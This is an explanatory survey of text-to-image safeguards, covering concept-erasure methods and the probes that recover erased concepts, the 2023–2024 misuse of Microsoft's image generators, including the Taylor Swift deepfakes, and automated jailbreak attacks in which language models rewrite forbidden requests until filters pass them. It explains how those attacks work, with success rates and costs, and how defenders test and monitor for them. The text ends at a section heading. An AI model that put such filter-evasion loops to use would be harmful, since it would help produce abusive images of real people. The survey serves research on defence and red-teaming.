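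In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned the models on images that seemed unrelated. Some of the erased concepts came back even though nobody was attacking the models, an effect they named concept resurgence. A developer who erased dogs and later fine-tuned the model to improve its landscapes could bring the dogs back by accident, and would need to repeat the safety tests after every update.

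### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) propose that erasure can work in two ways. If the erased concept is "dog", guidance-based avoidance teaches the model to steer away from dogs when the prompt asks for one, but leaves its ability to draw them largely intact. Destruction-based removal makes dog pictures themselves improbable, so a model steered towards a dog produces something similar, perhaps a fox.

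ESD and UCE are their main examples of avoidance. For destruction, they used two blunter methods. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting noise in pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

W = W₀ − 1.75 × (W_dog − W₀)

If training on dogs raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, the edited model uses 0.50 − 1.75 × 0.02 = 0.465.

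Lu and colleagues erased ten objects, among them a breed of spaniel, and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then looked for remaining knowledge with four kinds of probe:

- Optimised inputs. They ran textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk.
- Visual context. They hid the centre of a picture and had the edited model fill it in, or had the original model do the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finish.
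- Extra noise. They added noise after each denoising step, so that the process could wander into regions the edited model normally avoids.
- Tracing. They watched how the pictures changed as the erasure grew stronger.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the recognition rate for concepts the edit should have left alone, so higher is better there. ESD-x edits only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u edits other layers. RECE is a variant of UCE that repeatedly finds embeddings that still produce the concept and removes them. STEREO also searches for such inputs before erasing.

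| Method | Plain prompts | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Original does first 10 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
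| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to erase the concept when tested with plain prompts. Textual inversion shows clear differences between them, and Lu and colleagues judged it the strongest probe overall. UCE and both versions of ESD failed against every kind of attack, which is consistent with avoiding the concept, while gradient ascent behaved most like destroying it.

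Several methods fit neither description well. STEREO resisted the optimised inputs, but the erased concept came back in 3.2% of pictures when the original model ran the first five steps, and in 21.2% when it ran the first ten. The task-vector model also resisted textual inversion, but it filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* when given the rest of the painting. RECE looks robust against UnlearnDiffAtk but weak against textual inversion.

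Some of these probes are less informative than they appear. In the filling-in test, the hidden square covered only 19% of the picture, and the classifier scored the whole picture. It recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of pictures with every method, probably in large part because the concept was visible outside the hidden square. The extra-noise probe generated 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. A model that draws the concept 1% of the time has a 21% chance of drawing it at least once in 24 independent tries, so repetition could explain much of ESD-u's 27.7%.

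Tracing showed that as the edit grew stronger, gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to settle on one consistent substitute for the erased concept, while ESD produced a wide variety of pictures. This fits the two proposed mechanisms, although Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an avoidance method can also produce a consistent substitute.

The methods that removed concepts most thoroughly also did the most damage to other concepts. Gradient ascent and STEREO left other concepts recognisable in only about 52% of pictures, compared with 75% for UCE. Part of their apparent robustness may come from this damage, because a model that draws everything badly will also draw erased concepts, such as garbage trucks, badly when attacked.

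### Training against the attack

Developers have responded to these attacks by running them during erasure. To erase "dog", for example, AdvUnlearn searches for a string that still makes the model generate a dog, and erases that string instead of the plain word. RACE also trains against adversarial inputs. Over several rounds, STEREO collects prompts that recover the concept, and then it erases them.

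Li and colleagues argue that these methods still use a poor target. ESD pushes the model away from its prediction for one particular word, which may sit at the edge of a group of related words. Erasing "dog" might then affect "puppy" but leave "hound" almost untouched. AEGIS replaces the word with an embedding, adjusted during training to stay close to both the original and the edited model's predictions for the concept. Li and colleagues believe this embedding lies nearer the centre of the group. To protect other concepts, AEGIS removes part of any update that would push the weights directly away from their original values.

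After AEGIS erased churches, P4D recovered them for 28% of prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk for 6% and Ring-A-Bell for 8%. In the same order, the rates were 42%, 28% and 18% for STEREO, and 62%, 58% and 30% for AdvUnlearn. AEGIS raised FID from 16.70 to 19.06, slightly less than STEREO and AdvUnlearn did. Scissorhands resisted the attacks about as well as AEGIS, but its FID of 68.02 indicates that it severely degraded the model's images. AEGIS was weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where Ring-A-Bell recovered churches for 24% of prompts.

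PARSE, the method that Saha and colleagues published in July 2026, needs no retraining of the model's weights. It first measures how each token in the text encoder's vocabulary steers the denoising. Tokens that steer like "dog", and whose pictures do show dogs, go on an erase list, and the rest go on a list to keep. The program then removes the erase directions from the cross-attention signals:

P = I − EEᵀ

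The program takes each direction to erase, removes whatever it shares with the directions to keep, and uses what remains as the columns of E. Suppose the developer wants to erase "dog", which produces the signal (0.8, 0.6), and keep "wolf", which produces (1, 0). Removing the shared part from "dog" leaves (0, 0.6), so the program deletes the second direction. "Dog" becomes (0.8, 0), a weaker version of the "wolf" signal, and "wolf" is unchanged.

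The keep list averages about 40,000 tokens, but this model's token embeddings have only 768 dimensions. Protecting every kept token exactly would leave no direction to erase, so the program can protect only a smaller set of directions. As a result, the model may generate some rare subjects less well.

Finally, PARSE runs textual inversion up to five times to find embeddings that still recover the concept, and adds their directions to E if they do not conflict with the directions to keep. Each edit takes about 11 minutes on one data-centre GPU. The preparation beforehand takes about five hours on eight of these GPUs, but it can be reused.

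Saha and colleagues compared the defences on garbage trucks. The attack columns show how often the truck came back.

| Method | Plain prompts | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 96.2% | 97.1% | 92.0% | 14.23 |
| ESD | 3.2% | 93.8% | 40.0% | 14.43 |
| RACE | 0.0% | 92.7% | 15.9% | 17.74 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 91.3% | 2.0% | 14.98 |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 16.42 |
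| PARSE | 0.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 14.42 |

Training against computed prompts gave AdvUnlearn almost no protection against learned embeddings. STEREO and PARSE resisted both kinds of attack, and PARSE hardly worsened FID. But PARSE uses textual inversion to find the weaknesses it repairs, so it was tested against a kind of attack it was designed to resist. A different kind of search could be more effective, and Saha and colleagues list stronger searches as future work.

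The two 2026 papers also report very different results for the older defences. For Van Gogh's style, Li and colleagues measured UnlearnDiffAtk success rates of 38% against AdvUnlearn and 30% against STEREO, while Saha and colleagues measured 4% and 0%. Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network, which may have weakened methods designed for other parts of the model. Their Van Gogh table also gives three pairs of older methods identical success rates under both P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, which may be a copying error. Whether a new method appears to beat AdvUnlearn therefore depends heavily on which team's AdvUnlearn results are used.

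As in the celebrity test, FID can miss damage to other subjects. STEREO's FID is only slightly worse than the original model's, but Lu and colleagues found that STEREO often spoiled other objects and styles. Chatthee and colleagues attribute most of this damage to the erasing step rather than the search for adversarial prompts. If they are right, developers could combine a thorough search with a gentler erasing step, which is roughly what PARSE is designed to do.

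### Recovery or relearning

A developer could object that textual inversion and fine-tuning teach the model the concept again. The tester supplies pictures of garbage trucks, and people use textual inversion to make a generator draw subjects it has no word for. On this view, getting the edited model to draw a garbage truck shows only that it can still learn.

The objection does not apply to Ring-A-Bell, P4D or UnlearnDiffAtk, because a short string cannot describe a truck or a church. It applies somewhat to learned embeddings, which consist of hundreds of freely chosen numbers, and strongly to inverted pictures and fine-tuning on the concept itself.

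Two results suggest that learned embeddings do more than teach an edited model the erased concept again. Embeddings learned on the original model often worked on the edited ones, as Weng and colleagues found. Textual inversion also almost always failed on models edited with gradient ascent, so it cannot make every model draw a given subject. But gradient ascent had damaged the model in general, which might explain the failure.

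The distinction may not matter to an operator who only wants to prevent pictures of dogs, since the attacker gets the picture either way. It matters a great deal to an artist if a company has told her that its model no longer contains her style.

The most direct control would be a model that never knew the concept. A researcher could train two small generators on the same data, except that one dataset contains no dogs, and then erase dogs from the generator that knows them. Both would face the same attack, with the same reference pictures and the same number of steps:

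evidence of remaining knowledge = recovery rate (erased) − recovery rate (never knew)

If the attack produced dogs in 90% of pictures from the erased model and 85% from a model never trained on dogs, it would mostly be teaching the erased model what dogs look like. If the second figure were 10%, most of the knowledge would have survived the erasure. Training a full-sized generator twice would be very expensive, but small ones would be enough to compare attacks. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues ran this control.

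Simpler controls need only the edited model. A tester could teach the model an invented object and garbage trucks, using the same number of pictures for each, and see whether it learns garbage trucks much faster. Or the tester could supply pictures of a single breed of dog and check whether the model then draws other breeds, which it could not have learned from those pictures. Fine-tuning on unrelated images, as Suriyakumar and colleagues did, avoids supplying the erased concept, provided someone has checked that, for example, no dogs appear in the background.

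## Bing Image Creator, Microsoft Designer and the Taylor Swift images, 2023 to 2024

The people who misused Microsoft's image generators in 2023 and 2024 needed only a web browser, whereas recovering an erased concept takes some programming and usually a copy of the model. On 3 October 2023, Microsoft made DALL-E 3, OpenAI's newest generator at the time, free to all users of its Bing search engine, according to Media Matters, a group that monitors right-wing media in the United States. Within days, users of the anonymous message board 4chan were organising to make racist pictures with it. In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views on X, formerly Twitter, and reporters traced them to forums where people used Microsoft's tools.

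### October 2023

The first reports concerned images of cartoon characters. On 4 October 2023, 404 Media described how users of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator had placed them in scenes of the September 11 attacks. The OECD recorded the case as a hazard rather than an incident in *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023), because nobody had yet reported any harm.

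By the next day, the pictures were part of a campaign. 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* describes a visual guide with instructions to generate pictures, caption them to look like political advertising, and post them on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) counted 254 posts with the generator's address on one 4chan board in the first days of October. Media Matters found hundreds of posts that linked to it, with more than 100,000 replies in total. Many replies included a picture that looked AI-generated, but neither outlet's count shows how many pictures came from Bing.

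Bellingcat also tested the service and saw two kinds of refusal. Some prompts failed at once, apparently because they contained a word on a fixed list. Others passed this check, but the service withheld the picture after generation had begun. The list blocked the best-known names associated with Nazi rule but often let less familiar ones through. Users could also get around it by describing a scene without naming what made it objectionable. Bellingcat got a recognisable image of an Islamic State execution from a prompt that did not mention the group.

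The same thing could happen to the dog-free service. If it blocks the word "dog", a user can ask for a furry animal that fetches its owner's slippers. The image checker then has to recognise the dog, which is fairly easy. It is much harder to recognise that a cartoon character in an aeroplane refers to a massacre, because nothing in the picture is forbidden on its own.

Microsoft's competitors Midjourney, Leonardo.Ai and Stable Diffusion also accepted a Nazi-themed prompt that Bellingcat had used on Bing. But Bing's pictures contained more explicit Nazi symbols, while Midjourney seemed particularly good at keeping them out. The other generators also had more trouble with complicated scenes. DALL-E 3's ability to handle such scenes therefore probably made the misuse worse, because an indirect description works only if the generator follows it closely. Bellingcat compared only a few prompts,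 so its tests cannot rank the services reliably.

Microsoft told Bellingcat that it was adding guardrails and filters, and that some people were using the tool in ways it had not intended. OpenAI pointed out that Microsoft ran its own safeguards for DALL-E 3. Neither company named a specific change.

A Washington Post test later that year suggests the fixes were narrow. According to The Decoder, the newspaper's columnist found that a prompt for violent pictures of politicians still worked with a few small changes. Microsoft had ignored earlier reports sent through its usual feedback forms. OpenAI's product, which used the same generator, blocked the prompt.

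### From 4chan to X

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the Taylor Swift images to a 4chan community. For weeks, its members had held daily competitions to find wordings that evaded filters and produced sexual images of famous women, according to The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (2024). Swift was not their most frequent target. Members praised one another's results and asked for the prompts.

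The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) reports Graphika's finding that the first sexually explicit AI image of Swift appeared in the 4chan thread on 6 January. Graphika found that such images reached Telegram on 17 January and X a day later. The Daily Mail reported that a website known for sexualised pictures of celebrities had already posted them on 15 January. This may explain why NBC New York reported a watermark from an older site for fake celebrity nudes.

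The images went viral on X on 24 January. One post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in about 17 hours before X suspended the account, according to figures from The Verge quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. The Guardian reported 47 million views, as quoted in AI Incident Database's *Significant Increase in Deepfake Nudes of Taylor Swift Circulating on Social Media*. NBC counted 27 million in 19 hours. The outlets may have counted at different times or looked at different posts. View counts can also include repeat views by the same person.

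Suspending the account did not stop other users from reposting the images. On 27 January, X blocked searches for Swift's name, then restored them two days later. The spread slowed only after the block, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*. The block was in effect a word filter, and it also kept people from finding harmless posts about her.

### The evidence about Designer

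Microsoft Designer was a free tool that also generated images with DALL-E 3. In the original reporting, as quoted by Platformer, 404 Media said that a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women used at least one Microsoft generator and had posted the viral pictures a day before they flooded X. Many accounts go further and state as fact that Designer produced the pictures. Platformer itself wrote this, as did Columbia Journalism Review, which credited 404 Media with the finding.

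Graphika traced the images to a 4chan community but did not identify the tool used to make them. Users in a thread there encouraged others to evade the safeguards of DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator. Any of these, or a program nobody mentioned, could have produced the images.

OpenAI denied that the pictures came from ChatGPT or its API, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. The denial did not cover Designer, which Microsoft ran with its own filters. Microsoft neither confirmed nor ruled out Designer's role, and was still investigating in early February. It said it had strengthened its systems "out of extreme caution", according to GeekWire.

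The reporting established that people in the groups that circulated the Swift images also used Designer to make sexual pictures of celebrities. The timing and the groups' habits make it plausible that the Swift images came from Designer too, but this is an inference. The best evidence would be Microsoft's own records of prompts and outputs.

Microsoft's changes to Designer are better documented than Designer's role in making the Swift images. On Friday 26 January, the company told 404 Media that it was investigating and that users who repeatedly broke its rules could lose access. It then added protections, 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. Platformer wrote that Microsoft had blocked the relevant keywords within hours of the story gaining attention. On 30 January, 4chan users were still asking for fake images of Swift, but their requests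 don't show that Designer was still producing them.

If Designer was the source, Microsoft's delay was mostly in noticing the misuse. The first image appeared 19 days before 404 Media's report, in a public thread where participants were exchanging prompts. Microsoft staff following the thread could have tested those prompts on Designer and looked for accounts that used them.

### Shane Jones's warnings

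Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, had already told his managers on 1 December 2023 that he had found a way around DALL-E 3's guardrails. According to GeekWire, they sent him to an internal system for reporting security incidents. The team there closed the case the same day because the report did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or user accounts, and suggested that he try OpenAI's website.

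He did so on 9 December and received no reply. Five days later, he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers wanted the letter taken down immediately, and he deleted it. On 30 January, after the Swift images had spread, he wrote to Washington state's attorney general and members of Congress, calling the images an example of the abuse he had worried about.

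Microsoft and OpenAI said they had investigated Jones's technique and that it did not bypass their safety filters. Jones replied that Microsoft had still not contacted him about it. Both sides could be right if, for example, the technique defeated a protection inside the model but a product's outer filter still blocked the image. Jones gave no evidence that anyone had used his technique to make the Swift images, so the episode supports his general warning more than his specific claim.

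On 6 March 2024, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board with a complaint that was easier to test. It concerned Copilot Designer, the new name for Bing Image Creator. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes his concern that the tool added harmful content that users had not asked for. For example, a plain request for a car accident sometimes produced a picture that included a sexualised woman.

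The television network CNBC repeated his tests and got similar results, according to GZERO Media. The pictures included sexualised women in violent scenes, teenagers with assault rifles and underage drinking. This was about five weeks after Microsoft had tightened Designer's restrictions. Those changes may well have worked against the prompts they targeted, but these pictures came from harmless requests.

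Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of these problems. He had an interest in showing that Microsoft could do better, but the Washington Post had seen the same difference between the two products. Microsoft could therefore have reduced the harm without waiting for a new generator, though stricter filters would probably have blocked more harmless requests too.

Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended its internal reporting channels. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reported that Jones wrote that the company had refused to take the product down until it had better safeguards. Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* reported that he also asked for public disclosures about the risks and a different age rating in Google's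 app store.

### A crowd without a technical method

SneakyPrompt and similar attacks searched for prompts automatically. On 4chan, many people searched by hand. Suppose the dog-free service stops 99% of attempts to generate a dog. After 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 99.3%. Real attempts are not independent, because people improve on one another's ideas, which probably raises the odds further. Anyone who succeeds can post the wording for everyone else, so even a strong filter may not last long on a popular free service.

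The skill required had also fallen sharply. According to 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet*, making a fake of Swift six years earlier took thousands of pictures of her face, powerful hardware and a lot of patience. By 2024, free online tools from large companies could make one.

Researchers had mostly measured how many adversarial prompts got past safeguards. Jones's complaints also raised the question of whether a company that offers a generator to the public must act on reports, warn users, set a suitable age limit or withdraw a product it cannot yet control. Politicians focused first on the people who make such images. In the same week as X's search block, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue them, according to the OECD's *AI-generated Taylor Swift deepfake porn prompts platform bans and US legislation* (2024).

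Platformer had warned that tighter hosted services would not be enough, because free open-source tools would soon make more realistic images. Events on 4chan partly confirmed this. In the Graphika report *Abusing Athletes*, López G. (2026) found that users of the same kind of boards had made sexual images of five female Olympic athletes with LoRAs and models running on their own computers. She attributes the move to local tools partly to stricter limits on mainstream ones.

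The stricter limits may have helped, since many users now depend on more skilled members to fulfil their requests, at least until someone shares a finished LoRA. López G. does not give a total number of images, so it is unclear from her report whether the abuse declined. Some people kept using hosted services. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes 404 Media on a Telegram community whose members later looked for ways around the limits of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

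## Language models that rewrite prompts, 2023 to 2026

The 4chan users traded and improved wordings by hand, but a language model can automate this work. From late 2023, researchers built attacks in which a language model rewrites a forbidden request as ordinary prose. Earlier programs such as SneakyPrompt had replaced forbidden words with meaningless ones, which newer services were getting better at rejecting. Deng and Chen (2023) report in *Divide-and-Conquer Attack* that DALL-E 3 already blocked the prompts that SneakyPrompt had found for DALL-E 2.

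Fluent prompts also get past perplexity filters. In *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024) compared prompts used against DALL-E 3. Those from their own attack, JailFuzzer, had an average perplexity of 31, compared with 797 for SneakyPrompt's. When they added a perplexity filter to Stable Diffusion 1.4, JailFuzzer still succeeded every time, but it needed an average of 7.8 queries instead of 7.0.

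### How the loop works

Suppose an attacker wants the dog-free service to draw a dog on a beach. A language model proposes a wording without the word "dog", and the service refuses it. The model proposes another, and the service returns an empty beach. A judge, such as a vision-language model or a CLIP similarity score, detects no dog in the image. The model keeps revising the wording until the judge detects a dog or the attacker runs out of queries.

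The attacker can use each response to infer why the attempt failed. A refusal suggests that the prompt filter blocked the text. A blacked-out image suggests that the generator drew a dog and the image checker blocked it. An empty beach suggests that the wording was too vague or that the service softened the request.

### Describing the parts of a picture

Deng and Chen's attack does not need this feedback. A language model splits the forbidden picture into parts, such as the characters, clothes, actions and background. It describes each part in neutral terms and joins the descriptions into one prompt. For the beach scene, one sentence might describe fur, another a lead and a third an animal running after a ball, and no sentence would be forbidden by itself.

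*Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (Deng and Chen, 2023), a later version of the paper, covers 100 requests for violence, gore, crime, discrimination or erotic content. Six language models turned them into 3,600 prompts. On DALL-E 3, the bypass rate was 76.6% with the most successful language model, 74.8% with GPT-4 and 46.8% with a small open model. Erotic requests were the hardest to get past the filters, with a bypass rate of 44% using GPT-4. On Midjourney V6, the overall rate was 64%, based on only 25 prompts.

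OpenAI reportedly retired DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in May 2026, so outsiders can no longer repeat the DALL-E tests. Midjourney can change its filters at any time, so the 64% figure applies only to the service as Deng and Chen tested it.

### Two agents and a memory

JailFuzzer, which Dong and colleagues originally called Atlas, repeatedly rewrites a prompt using two agents. The first, a vision-language model, looks at the service's response and writes several new wordings. The second, a language model, imitates the service's filter using examples of prompts that passed or failed, and scores the candidates. The program sends only the best one to the service, which saves queries. Both agents draw on a memory of earlier attempts. Without it, the bypass rate against Stable Diffusion 1.4's built-in checker fell from 100% to 82%, and the average number of queries rose from 7 to 12.

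Dong and colleagues also tested JailFuzzer against a classifier that blocked pictures of dogs and cats. After they told JailFuzzer's agents what the classifier blocked, the agents got past it for 94% to 97% of requests, with an average of 6 to 10 queries. On DALL-E 3, JailFuzzer succeeded for about 80% of requests and needed 14 to 15 queries.

The DALL-E 3 result is weaker than it looks. Dong and colleagues counted a success if the service returned an image that CLIP scored as similar enough to the forbidden request. But Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *JANUS* that a picture of a clothed person can score highly for a request for a nude one. Dong and colleagues also used FID to compare their images with real sexual or violent photographs. The DALL-E 3 images scored 309, slightly worse than the 299 for Stable Diffusion images of unrelated subjects. They attribute the poor score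 to DALL-E 3's distinctive style, but the service may also have softened many of the pictures.

### Training before the attack

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, moved the trial and error into training. Their attack, PromptTune, has a language model rewrite each training prompt in two ways and sends both versions to the target. CLIP compares the resulting images with the original request, and further training teaches the language model to prefer the better version. The trained model then writes prompts for new requests without feedback. *Reason2Attack* (2025) also trains a language model for this task, and reports that an earlier attack, which relied on a single rewrite by a model without such training, had a low success rate.

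Jiang and colleagues tested PromptTune on the open model SDXL-Turbo, but not on a commercial service. Training raised the rate at which PromptTune bypassed a text classifier from 23–29% to 70–83%, depending on the set of prompts. PromptTune was much less effective against MACE, a concept erasure method. It made the images from MACE's edited model hardly more similar to the forbidden requests.

JANUS, published in March 2026, does not use a language model at all. It draws prompts from a mixture of two probability distributions:

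p = αN_dog + (1 − α)N_clean

N_dog produces prompts close to the forbidden request, and N_clean produces prompts close to the same request with the forbidden words removed. The filter catches most prompts when α is near 1. More pass when α is near 0, but the pictures tend to lack a dog. JANUS adjusts α according to which prompts pass and how strongly a detector reacts to the images.

Zheng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one of eight images passed the filters and a separate detector judged that image unsafe. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, another open model, JANUS succeeded 43.15% of the time, compared with 25.30% for the best earlier attack. It succeeded only 2.59% of the time on Midjourney and 3.39% on DALL-E 3. The last figure may be too high, because the bypass rates for the two filters in the same table multiply to only 1.6%.

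These results are far below JailFuzzer's 80% on DALL-E 3, even though JANUS is newer. JANUS's stricter definition of success probably explains much of the difference.

### Working out how a service defends itself

*Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) presented MIND, an attack that builds a profile of the target's safeguards. It sorts the target's responses into refusals, blocked images, softened images, forbidden images that do not match the request, and successes. From these it estimates how strict the target is, whether it relies more on checking text or images, and how likely each concept is to trigger a block.

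When a service refuses or softens a request, another language model judges which concept was responsible. MIND then updates the estimate for that concept:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.3 × (1 − old estimate) × confidence

Suppose MIND starts with an estimate of 0.20 for "lead" and attributes a refusal to that word with 90% confidence. The estimate rises to 0.42, and a second such refusal would raise it to 0.57. The language model that writes the prompts receives advice based on these estimates, so it can describe something other than leads.

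Yang and colleagues ran MIND and several older attacks on 95 sexual prompts from the I2P set. They tested SDXL, an open model, and three commercial systems from Alibaba, ByteDance and Google. In the last row, an image also had to match the original request closely enough.

| Attack | SDXL | Wan-2.5 | Seedream-5.0 | Gemini-3-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 5.3% | 9.5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 9.5% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
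| JailFuzzer | 18.9% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 63.2% | 30.5% | 32.6% | 22.1% |
| MIND | 97.9% | 91.6% | 86.3% | 70.5% |
| MIND, stricter criterion | 95.8% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 57.9% |

MMA-Diffusion's jumbled strings did much better than the fluent prompts from JailFuzzer and Divide-and-Conquer. Services that want to stop fluent prompts therefore still need to guard against jumbled ones.

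MIND's results may be somewhat inflated because it used the same detector, NudeNet, to guide the search and to judge the final images, so the search could have favoured pictures that NudeNet mistook for nudity. Unsuitable settings may also have weakened the older attacks. Against Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 12.6% for JailFuzzer, whereas Dong and colleagues had reported 100% with their looser criterion.

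MIND beat one image classifier every time, but several safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.5 held up better. It succeeded 36.8% of the time after concept erasure with ESD and 55.8% of the time against Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each denoising step away from unsafe content. Adding the built-in image checker to Safe Latent Diffusion made no real difference (57.9%), but adding a text classifier as well cut the rate to 24.2%. The text classifier probably forced MIND to use vaguer wording, which gave Safe Latent Diffusion less explicit content to suppress. An operator may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of safeguard than from adding another check on the same image.

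### Queries, money and skill

Divide-and-Conquer writes its prompts without querying the target. JailFuzzer needed 14 to 15 queries per request on DALL-E 3, and MIND averaged 14 on SDXL. MIND needed 25 without its profile of the target's safeguards.

PromptTune needs no queries to write a new prompt, but building its training set took 132,000 queries, two for each of 66,000 prompts. An attacker would have to use the model for roughly 9,000 requests before it saved queries compared with JailFuzzer, so training it makes sense only for a large operation. PromptTune can also give another attack a better starting point. Against a text classifier, it cut SneakyPrompt's average from 6.6 queries to 3.5 on one set of prompts and raised the bypass rate from 51% to 96%.

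The attacks take little money or time. Divide-and-Conquer cost an average of 3.5 cents per prompt with GPT-4, or about 5 cents for each prompt that passed DALL-E 3's filters, excluding the price of the images. JANUS took an average of 88 seconds per success on a consumer graphics card, compared with 1,551 seconds for MMA-Diffusion.

Designing these attacks takes expertise, but most of the teams published their code, so running one may take only basic programming. Some language models refuse to help, however. Dong and colleagues avoided GPT-4 because of its safeguards, and *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026), which describes an attack that uses several debating agents, gives the same reason for using DeepSeek V3 instead. Companies that offer language models can therefore make such attacks harder. But Deng and Chen got GPT-4 to write their prompts, and Yang and colleagues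 used an open model without the usual restrictions.

### Running the loop as a test

An operator can run the same loop on its own generator to find and fix failures before release, which is called automated red-teaming. FLIRT (feedback loop in-context red teaming) gives the language model earlier attempts as examples, so that it learns from what worked. ART is meant to protect ordinary users from receiving a forbidden picture after a harmless request. For the dog-free service, such a test could find requests, like the one for a family picnic, that produce a dog even though the user didn't ask for one.

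A program can keep trying long after a human tester would have stopped. In one of Dong and colleagues' experiments, JailFuzzer bypassed the safeguards for 33% of requests after the first round, 62% after the second and 97% after the third. A red team that stopped after one round would have missed about two-thirds of these bypasses. A program can also repeat the whole test after every update and try thousands of combinations of subject, style and setting.

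Automated tests can find only what their judge can detect. Human testers are probably still better at spotting a picture that is offensive only in context, like the cartoon scenes that users made with Bing. They can also check whether attacks that the judge marked as successful really worked.

### Detecting repeated requests

When a loop sends 14 versions of the same request, the wordings differ but must all describe roughly the same picture, so their embeddings will probably be similar. An operator can look for this similarity by comparing each new request with the account's recently refused requests, and can send suspicious accounts to a human reviewer.

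Suppose the dog-free service flags any account with at least five refusals in 20 requests. If its filters wrongly block 2% of harmless requests and the errors are independent, the service will flag about 1 in 26,000 innocent users who make 20 requests. The real share will be higher, because someone whose picture of a wolf was wrongly blocked will often reword the request and try again. This is a good reason to review an account before suspending it.

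Monitoring will not catch every attack, because attackers can spread their queries over several accounts or practise on an open model first. Divide-and-Conquer may need only one query, which looks like any other long description. Still, Deng and Chen were able to send all 3,600 of their prompts to DALL-E 3, although it probably refused more than a thousand. This suggests that a stricter monitor could have caught more, but they may have used several accounts.

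Dong and colleagues note that a service is less likely to deny access to an attacker who sends fewer queries. But the only limit they place on the attacker is the number of queries. A useful test of monitoring would close an account after a set number of refusals and count the forbidden images the attacker had obtained by then.

### Retraining the filter

Operators can also add successful adversarial prompts to the filter's training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest using an attacking language model while training the generator, so that the generator learns not to produce harmful images even from adversarial prompts. Such training could help against known attacks, but an attacker can generate new wordings for a few cents each. A filter trained to block descriptions of fur, leads and running after balls may also block many harmless pictures.

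Another idea is to have a language model summarise a long prompt before the filter checks it, since the summary might reveal the forbidden subject. When Deng and Chen tried this, more than 95% of the summarised prompts still passed. They suggest checking the finished image as well, but warn that this costs more and takes longer.

### How long a prompt keeps working

Deng and Chen chose 180 prompts that had produced good images on DALL-E 3 and sent each one ten more times. Prompts written by GPT-4 passed on 83% of attempts on average, and those written by the best language model passed on 98%. Half of the prompts passed all ten times, and none passed fewer than six.

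These rates are high partly because the researchers selected prompts that had already worked. For example, *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* reports that in one test of Divide-and-Conquer with a text filter, the success rate was 16% for newly written prompts and 83% for reused ones.

Dong and colleagues found that when JailFuzzer's successful prompts were reused, they always passed text filters but passed most image checkers only 50% to 70% of the time, because the generator started from different noise. A user willing to try several times can still get past those checkers.

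Both experiments tested repeated use of prompts, but not how long the prompts kept working as a service changed. The clearest evidence that prompts stop working over time is that DALL-E 3 blocked SneakyPrompt's old ones, but OpenAI had changed both the generator and its safeguards by then. To measure how quickly prompts stop working, researchers would have to send the same set every week and record how many still produced the forbidden picture.

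## Why checking the prompt cannot settle what is drawn, 2023 to 2026

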